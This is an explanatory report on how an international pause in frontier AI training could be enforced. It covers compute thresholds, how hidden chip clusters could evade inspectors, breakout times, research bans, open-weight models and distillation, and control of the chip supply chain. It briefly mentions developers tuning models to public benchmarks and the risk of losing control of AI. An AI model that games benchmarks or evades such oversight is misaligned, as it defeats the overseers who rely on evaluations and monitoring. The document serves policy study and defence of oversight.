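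The formula leaves out several things that would help an evader. If the evader could obtain newer chips and its computing power grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, the 4.2 years in the table would shrink to 3.2. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and they worry that another such invention would come with little warning. An approach to AI outside present machine learning might need far less compute from the start.

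Other omissions make the results too pessimistic. An evader needs compute for experiments and failed runs, not just the final run, and it needs skilled people and good data. It probably gains less from new methods than a large laboratory does, because some of them work best at scale. Even after a successful run, 100 chips could operate only a limited number of copies of the model. Running the chips for longer helps only up to a point, because a long run ties the evader to the methods it started with. If a run would take more than 1/ln g years, or about 11 months when the yearly gain g is 3, the evader would do better to wait for improved methods and start later.

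The largest uncertainty is g, which a pause would change. Ending large experiments would slow research, while AI systems still in use could speed it up. The table is most useful for ruling out extreme claims. On these figures, a threshold becomes useless within months only if violators can hide thousands of chips or efficiency improves at the fastest estimated rates. A fixed threshold also can't hold for decades if research continues at close to its present pace.

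### Breakout time

A government could openly leave an agreement and start training in its declared data centres, since a pause would leave those chips in service for inference. A hundred thousand H100s would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁷ in less than ten months. This is the breakout time, the period the other parties have to respond. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on the same idea, with limits intended to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

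Breakout time shrinks as training methods improve, even if nobody breaks the rules. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that once required 10²⁷ FLOP would need about a ninth as much after two years, and the same data centre could reach it in one month instead of about nine.

This is a reason to set the threshold well below the level that seems dangerous. If the strongest permitted model is only slightly weaker than a dangerous one, the other parties may have no time to act after they detect a violation. A low threshold for new runs achieves little by itself, because a violator can start from the best model it already has, so Scher and colleagues add a separate limit on the further training of old models. They also want development to stop before AI can do much of the research on its successors. After that point, inference would itself shorten the breakout time,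 and inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for as well as what they train.

Under the draft agreement, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. Once the executive council called for an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines fit within a breakout time of a month, but a decision to impose sanctions or use force could easily take longer.

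Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would help far more. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or longer to rebuild. They decided against destruction because they think inspectors can monitor the chips and because people would lose the use of existing models. Capping annual chip production, which the draft also permits, would at least keep growth in the stock of chips from shortening the breakout time further.

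### Restrictions on research

Slowing research extends a pause more than shrinking hidden computing capacity does. With R at 100, slowing research enough to cut efficiency gains from threefold to 1.6-fold a year lengthens the catch-up time from 4.2 years to 9.8. Cutting the evader's chips tenfold lengthens it to only 6.3 years.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Without such a ban, at the threefold annual gain they assume, the allowance of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip in two and a half years, and consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and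 think it would be wrong to try.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check such a ban. It lists 28 possible measures but leaves open which research to forbid. To detect secret projects, it relies mainly on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who might receive rewards and asylum. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. At known laboratories, AI systems could read the code and flag forbidden work without showing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Permanent auditors could also work on site, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

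One of the more promising measures would restrict the use of new algorithms rather than their discovery. Inspectors would examine the code for training runs on declared chips and reject any runs that used unfamiliar methods. A group that secretly found a better algorithm could then not use it in the largest data centres without revealing it. The measure would not affect training in a hidden facility.

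Scher acknowledges that inspectors would miss some AI development. A study by Peter Barnett, cited in the paper, found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes more chips and is easier to notice. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, especially once AI systems can do most of the research. Such a project would need few people who might reveal it, and copies of an AI model are harder to track than scientists.

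A ban could still have a large effect even if some violations went undetected, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, a yearly gain of a factor of 3 would shrink to a factor of about 1.1, and the 4.2 years would become 42. AI systems doing the work of the missing researchers could undo much of this slowdown.

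One objection to a ban of this kind is that it restricts scientific freedom by controlling what people may study and tell each other. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. The draft also provides for interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. Much of the research needs no large facility that inspectors could visit, so enforcement would have to focus on people. Scher warns that governments could misuse the measures for political repression or excessive surveillance, and that even well-meaning officials might suppress legitimate research. The legal position in the United States is also uncertain. Certain information about nuclear weapons is secret there from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. The question stayed open because the government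 dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which had planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their case for doing so is stronger the longer the pause lasts. Over one year at a gain of 3, a regulator could compensate for continued research by setting the threshold three times lower at the outset. Over ten years the same gain compounds to a factor of about 59,000, and no adjustment of the threshold could make up for that. A ban on research therefore looks hard to justify for a pause of a year or two, but a halt meant to last for decades would probably need one. If a cap on large runs slows the discovery of better methods by itself, as Forethought argued, a pause could last longer without a ban.

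### The overhang objection

The overhang objection is that AI capability could jump suddenly when a pause ends. A reader commenting on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project, argued that if computing power is the bottleneck for AI, it will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, it would have four times as much. If methods had also improved threefold, its effective compute would be 12 times higher. Without a pause, it would have reached the same level by the same date, probably with better methods, because it would have learned from large experiments along the way. A pause therefore replaces a series of smaller steps, each of which would have given people a chance to notice problems, with one large step, but it doesn't make the laboratory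 more powerful than it would otherwise have been.

The parties could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and research during the pause. They could also end the pause in stages. Finke envisages raising the threshold gradually, with a condition attached to each increase. This works only if enforcement lasts until the final stage, at a time when companies have the most to gain from breaking the rules.

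In Gan's model, a laboratory could also use the extra chips for safety research. After waiting a year, it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original path of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half and spend the rest on safety research. Each advance then arrives exactly one year late, with no jump. But the laboratory has to accept the old pace when it could go much faster, so this answer to the objection also needs an enforced rule.

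### Early and late pauses

The same model shows why the timing of a pause could matter as much as its length. It treats the risk of losing control of AI as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e⁻ˢ

F is the capability of the best model, and F′ is how fast that capability rises. The term h is the danger from having such a model in use, and k is the danger from each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A pause makes F′ zero, which removes the danger from new steps while the pause lasts, but the danger from existing models continues because they stay in use.

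An extra month of waiting reduces the total hazard by about mA − w, where A is all the hazard still to come, m is the safety knowledge gained in the month and w is the hazard incurred while waiting. Early on, A is large because the most dangerous models lie ahead, and w is small because the current model is weak. Later, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because most of the dangerous steps are over, leaving less hazard for new knowledge to reduce, and a powerful model is already running.

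Gan quantifies this using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They cover an 18-month period, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If development continues at full speed, the risk of catastrophe over this period is 75%, with three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with research compute moved to safety work, cuts the risk to 15%. If safety research continues at its usual level, a pause that begins after month 15.9 increases the risk. If all the compute goes to customers instead, the threshold is month 14.8.

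The fall from 75 to 15% depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, so it is not independent evidence that pauses work. Gan set that productivity so that a year's delay at the start, with no growth in compute and safety work at its usual level, would lower the risk to 40%, a figure from the AI Futures Project. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause at any time would only add risk. The conclusion about timing is more robust, because a lower overall level of danger would reduce A and w in the same proportion and leave the turning point unchanged.

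Starting later could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models don't carry over to strong ones. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and that half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start moves from the beginning to month 9.2. The advantage is modest, with the risk falling to 27% instead of 30%.

### Conditions for leaving an agreement

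A government's promise to end a pause by a certain date can conflict with a promise not to end it before AI is safe enough. Gan's scenario allows at most 12 months of delay, the time a rival might need to catch up, and caps the hazard at about 1.6% per company per month. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both limits.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement that has succeeded. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that its goal had been met. The agreements deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Finke thinks a good condition for ending an agreement should track the real risk, leave governments some freedom, be easy to check and, preferably, have a precedent.

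A fixed expiry date is the easiest to check. But companies that expected the date to hold would spend the pause preparing for its end, which would add to the overhang, and they would lobby against renewal. A council of experts could track the risk more closely, but governments might reject its verdict because they care about different risks or tolerate more danger. Finke recommends an agreement that runs for a fixed period, during which an organisation founded at the start would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

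Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration with a review every three years. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had built a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and agreed on methods that work for systems far more capable than people. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that the halt might have to last for decades. Under the catch-up formula, their plan depends heavily on whether its ban on research works.

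Both proposals let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but their notice periods differ. Finke suggests four months, about the time the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to build one. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A shorter notice period protects a state that fears an outsider but gives less protection to the members that stay. If a departing state keeps 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after its obligations end, however long the notice was. Removing the hardware therefore matters more than the length of the notice, but a state determined to leave may refuse to hand it over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear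 Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

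## Open-weight models and the gap to the frontier

A limit on new training would leave every published open-weight model in circulation. By late 2026 the best of these were months behind the strongest models that American companies sold. Whether this makes a pause pointless depends mostly on what open-weight developers would do if the companies ahead of them stopped.

### What a download contains

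Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished product of its training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task and depend on it, because nobody else can alter or withdraw their copy. The developer therefore permanently loses control, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A court could order a website to delete the file, but the copies on other people's disks would still work.

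A model's weights alone are not enough to make a better model. They come without the training text, the graded exercises the developer used in post-training, and whatever its staff learned from failed experiments. A technical report may explain the design, but anyone training a successor still needs the data, the skill and, above all, the chips.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much easier it is to run a large model than to train one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Moonshot trained K3 to work with about 4 bits per parameter, so the weights are roughly 1.4 terabytes. One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run it,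 according to *Kimi K3*, an article by the chip-rental company Vast.ai. A user on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, said it needs about 21 H100s.

A good consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so most hobbyists can't run K3, but a university, a medium-sized company or anyone else who can rent a server can. Twenty-one H100s is only a little more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Smaller models fit under that limit. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, has about 750 billion parameters and would fit on eight H100s at 4 bits per parameter.

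Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's K2.5, which was released in January 2026 and is smaller than K3, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 450 H100s could do that in a year. The 21 H100s that can run K3 would need more than two decades.

### How far behind open models are

Analysts usually measure the gap by looking backwards, asking how long ago a closed model first performed as well as today's best open model. The forward-looking gap, the time open models will need to reach today's frontier, is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the difference and why the choice of benchmarks matters so much.

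The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, tries to reduce that dependence. It assumes that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where p is a model's expected score on a benchmark and C is its capability. D is the capability needed to score 50%, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI fits these values to all the available scores at once, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

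Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put the lag at three months, or 7 points, in October 2025. This increase is too small to show a trend, given the uncertainty in individual scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an interval of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

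K3 looked much closer to the frontier in the results that its developer, Moonshot, published. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or software tool use, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics in the whole set. K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. It lagged the frontier by less than two months on Artificial Analysis's popular index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score.

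Developers can also prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or hidden answers carry 60% of the weight. The top model's lead over the strongest open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point gap is to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released a week later. The best model already available to download was 26 points behind. Keeping questions or answers private explains only part of the change, because the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks.

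The gap has been studied most closely for hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks unaided. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

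GLM-5.3 followed two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. But the October summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind on several cyber tests combined. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

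These figures describe the largest open models. Smaller ones take slightly longer to catch up. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Models the leaders have not released

These comparisons use release dates, which favour the companies that release fastest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimates in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, partly for safety testing. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in house than Z.ai or Moonshot.

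For example, Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected organisations could use it. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and expected them to reach Mythos Preview's level around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

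In a pause, the leading developers would stop at the level of their unreleased models, so the relevant lead is the one measured from those models. If the leaders kept them private, followers would have nothing at that level to copy. If they released them during the pause, they would earn money but also let competitors learn from them.

### How followers keep up

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how companies with so little compute stay so close to the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho thinks followers gain something by copying methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can copy followers too, and a follower that learns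 a method on the day of a release still needs months to train a model with it.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. It also needs surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens of output from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold.

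American security agencies think distillation matters much more. In September 2026 they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, and they reached the models through a grey market of proxies and shared premium subscriptions. Anthropic had already alleged that three Chinese laboratories held 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

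China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was common practice, including in the United States, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance.

If the allegations are correct, the volume of text shows that the companies used distillation on a large scale, but not how much capability they gained from it. Lambert doubts that distillation was the major factor. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the improvement entirely to more post-training, in which the model practises many kinds of task and learns from its own results. Collecting another model's answers doesn't give a company the practice tasks or the software to run them at scale. Lambert gives more weight to fast releases, skilled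 staff, a narrower range of products and attention to public benchmarks.

Epoch AI's data suggest that developers behind the frontier get substantial outside help. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just below GPT-5's 150, less than six months after GPT-5 came out and with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Ordinary progress in methods could explain all of that compute saving only if efficiency improved more than a hundredfold a year, far above nearly every published estimate. Some of the saving therefore probably came from copying or distillation. Some may also reflect inefficiency at OpenAI, and Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

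### If the leaders stopped

Suppose American companies stopped training stronger models and Chinese companies did not. One argument is that the Chinese companies would catch up but not pull ahead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." An essay by Gradient Flow similarly argues that over-reliance on distillation limits how capable a Chinese model can become. Ho's analysis partly supports them, since neither copying nor distillation can take a company past the frontier. The company would have to find better methods itself, and Ho notes that companies with the most compute produced many of the important ones, including the Transformer and reasoning models. Followers would also lose the leader's example of which directions are worth pursuing.

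The opposite case is that these companies already make advances without a teacher model. DeepSeek invented methods that save compute, and Ho describes its work as evidence of great research taste. Moonshot reports that K3's design makes training about 2.5 times more efficient than K2's. When Artificial Analysis compared K3.1 Pro with the best American models, it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Nothing obvious prevents a company that can lead in one area of software work from leading in others.

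The tenfold gap in compute also matters less during a one-sided pause, because a follower then needs only enough compute to exceed a fixed level of capability, rather than to match a competitor whose resources keep growing. By the catch-up formula, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' training compute would catch up in about two years if efficiency triples each year, or in one year if it improves tenfold.

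Capability trends give a shorter estimate. According to scaling01, Z.ai has gained about 16 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14. At those rates, they would close an 8-point gap in six or seven months. Both had a leader to follow, so their progress would probably slow as they ran out of things to copy. Even at half the speed, they would catch up in about a year and then keep improving. Limits on the chips available to Chinese developers could lengthen that time.

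Followers, then, would probably pass a leader that stopped advancing, but more slowly than they caught up with it. Nobody has measured how much more slowly, because no leader has stopped for long enough. Bessent's "never" is true only of a company that does nothing except distil, and a company that catches up has a strong incentive to spend more on its own research.

A pause by the American companies alone could therefore hold back the frontier for between several months and perhaps two years. An agreement that also bound the Chinese developers would not have this limit, because they need large training runs too. Repeating the K2.5 run in three months, for example, would take about 1,800 H100s.

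Such an agreement would need a threshold low enough to cover leading open models. Epoch AI's training compute estimates for those released in the second half of 2025 and January 2026 are mostly between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose, at 10²⁴, would cover all of these runs. The plans of Miotti and Aguirre, with a ban at 10²⁷ and supervision from 10²⁵, would cover none of them. Such a rule would stop the largest American runs but let followers train much as before.

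Published weights also make a pause harder to enforce, because developers can improve a model considerably without training a new base model, as GLM-5.3 shows. A pause that forbade only large new models would still allow anyone with the weights, the skill and enough chips to make such improvements. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, but developers disclose too little about post-training for outsiders to judge whether that limit is low enough.

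### Developers that hold back their best models

Releasing a model openly is a business decision, and companies sometimes reverse it. In December 2025 Alibaba led the world in downloads of open models, but Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted that it had not released the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max. The following spring it also sold Qwen 3.6 Plus without releasing the weights. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has also moved towards closed ones, though it has promised open versions eventually. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success.

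Others still publish their best models but take more precautions. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and promised to publish the full weights after safety evaluations. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot published the weights less than two weeks after it began selling access to the model.

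If the strongest Chinese models became closed, their developers could monitor users and switch the models off, and new capabilities would spread more slowly. Competition between countries would not change. Lambert expects caution by individual companies to achieve little, because the least careful developer determines what becomes available. That objection applies to voluntary restraint and is weaker if a government bans publishing model weights and can enforce the ban.

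### Adapting instead of restraining

If someone openly releases every capability within months, containing AI can look futile, but another conclusion is that societies should use those months to prepare for its spread. Dangerous capabilities appear first in closed models, so developers can give defenders access before open models catch up. OpenAI, for example, lets only vetted security customers use GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during tests.

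Lambert calls the spread of strong hacking tools inevitable and wants governments or industry coalitions to organise large-scale preparations. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness also helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 while fending off an attack on its systems, and he says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. AISI also urges defenders to use the lag between frontier and open-weight models to prepare, but it does not claim that restraint is futile.

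A country can begin this approach without its rivals' consent, and most of the work would be necessary even during a successful pause, since the published models would still be there. The case for it is weaker on timing. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In an Epoch AI experiment that supports his point, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix may therefore help attackers before anyone has installed it.

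Supporters of a pause reply that the warning period is short because the frontier keeps moving. Defenders have four to seven months to prepare for one model, and a stronger one arrives before they finish. Halting development at the frontier would give them time to deal with existing dangers, so supporters see adaptation as a reason to pause rather than a substitute for pausing. Supporters also doubt that societies can adapt to every danger. Better software security offers little protection if developers lose control of a very capable system, and a careful laboratory's safety methods don't help if another developer publishes an equally capable model without them.

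A stronger objection from advocates of adaptation is that a pause by the leaders alone could end the warning period, which exists only because closed models are ahead. Once followers caught up with the American companies that had stopped, the next dangerous capability could appear first in a model that anyone can download, and defenders would have had no early access to it. A pause that also covered Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba would avoid this if its members could enforce the limit on training.

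## The chip supply chain as a point of control

Anyone can copy model weights and training methods at almost no cost, but few companies know how to run the factories that make chips. This is the strongest argument against the premise that violators of a pause become too many and too small to find. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes the AI race as driven by "a distributed ecosystem of capital, fear, and expertise that no single regulator commands". That description fits the people and the money better than the hardware. If governments controlled the output of a few chip companies, they could limit the number of parties able to train a frontier model, without having to search for each one.

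### From lithography machine to finished chip

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

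Both companies would be extremely hard to replace. China has probably come closest to building its own supply chain. Fithian told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Factories can use older machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing a layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips. The lithography monopoly therefore limits how many good chips an outsider can make but doesn't prevent it from making some.

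*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that only a few firms can fabricate AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives, but a customer can't simply move a design to another company's factory, and new factories take years to build.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply the model's weights fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and China's AI industry still relies on imports. The final step is advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense connections. TSMC does most of this too.

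Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory may be better points of control than processor fabrication. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A limit on this packaging or memory would therefore affect little besides AI, whereas a general limit on advanced processors would also affect phones and laptops. This advantage could shrink, because AI's share of processor production is likely to rise as chip designers adopt newer manufacturing processes.

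Western countries and their allies do not control every input to chip production. Eichengreen and colleagues add refined rare earths and high-purity quartz to the list of materials with few sources, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. Each side could therefore obstruct the other's production, which gives both some ability to enforce an agreement, or to retaliate if there is none.

### Who has the computing power

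A small group of American companies owns most of the large AI data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are together committing more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, mostly for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Developers of frontier models often rent the chips they use. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic, for example, has used chips owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX and has begun to return some. A regulator could therefore reach most training capacity through the owners of a few dozen very large sites, even if it had no direct control over the developers.

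Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The gap in production is even wider in 2026. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, mostly at factories in Taiwan. The estimates for China's Huawei are the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

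A ratio like this is more useful for judging competition than for judging whether a pause can be enforced, which depends on absolute numbers. A B300 is somewhat more than twice as fast as an H100, so even the low estimate for Huawei comes to about 140,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer had all of these chips in one place and used them as efficiently as Nvidia chips, it could repeat the training run for GPT-6 Astra in three or four months. In practice, many customers share Huawei's output, and linking so many weaker chips is difficult. Even so, it would not be safe to leave a country out of a pause just because it makes only 1 or 2% of the world leader's output.

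### An agreement to monitor every large cluster

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would control chips at every stage from factory to use. The institute has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, and the draft would stop development until researchers know how to prevent that. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Neither would have to trust the other or the coalition's technical body, because each could also use its own intelligence services to check compliance.

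The coalition would start by finding existing chips. Intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, short-notice inspections and information from whistleblowers. Owners would then have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and some universities but very few individuals.

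Meanwhile, officials would track new chips from the factory to a monitored facility. Otherwise, the list of known chips would be out of date as soon as the coalition compiled it. Tracking is also the easiest part of the plan, because inspectors would only have to watch a small number of factories.

Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted work. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing the whole agreement in stages, each building on the last, because they do not think governments would adopt it in one step.

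Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and to the equipment and materials needed to make them. If that failed, members could use sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues consider worldwide coverage essential. They estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

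They judge that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They admit that it would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. Waiting would make the plan harder to carry out as chips spread and new suppliers ease the bottlenecks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, nonetheless names the plan as one of two models for an international deal. He works at the AI Futures Project and wants a pause as soon as possible.

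Monitoring of this kind assumes that existing models are safe to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which analyses a regime based on the draft, explains that once catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would need to find even small clusters that could run one. The concentrated supply chain would then help much less.

A second weakness is that chips capable of training AI models keep working, and their number may continue to grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 under inspection. If both sides keep adding chips for permitted uses, the breakout time shrinks. The production cap in Scher and colleagues' draft could prevent this, but it would also limit how many people could use existing models.

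### Chips that cannot train

The "hardwired pause" is meant to remove that conflict between using AI and preventing further training. More than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. The idea of stopping chip production is older, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a moratorium among the plans it examines. The newer proposal would replace the chips no longer made with ones that can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training a new frontier model.

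Factories would stop making training-capable chips when the pause began. Inference-only chips take time to design and produce, so the existing training-capable chips would continue to serve users until replacements arrived. Governments would have to register these older chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Owners would retire them as the inference-only chips became available. Training-capable chips might remain only in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared and transparent work. Eichengreen and colleagues think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

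The two plans are therefore more alike at the start than they appear. Until inference-only chips are plentiful, which would take years, the hardwired pause needs a register and inspections much like those in Scher and colleagues' plan. After that, the hardwired pause could give inspectors less to do each year and lengthen breakout time instead of shortening it.

Training and inference both begin by passing data through the model's weights to compute an output. In training, the chip must also store the intermediate results, work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and change the weights. A designer could try to limit a chip to inference by leaving out the hardware that any of these extra steps needs.

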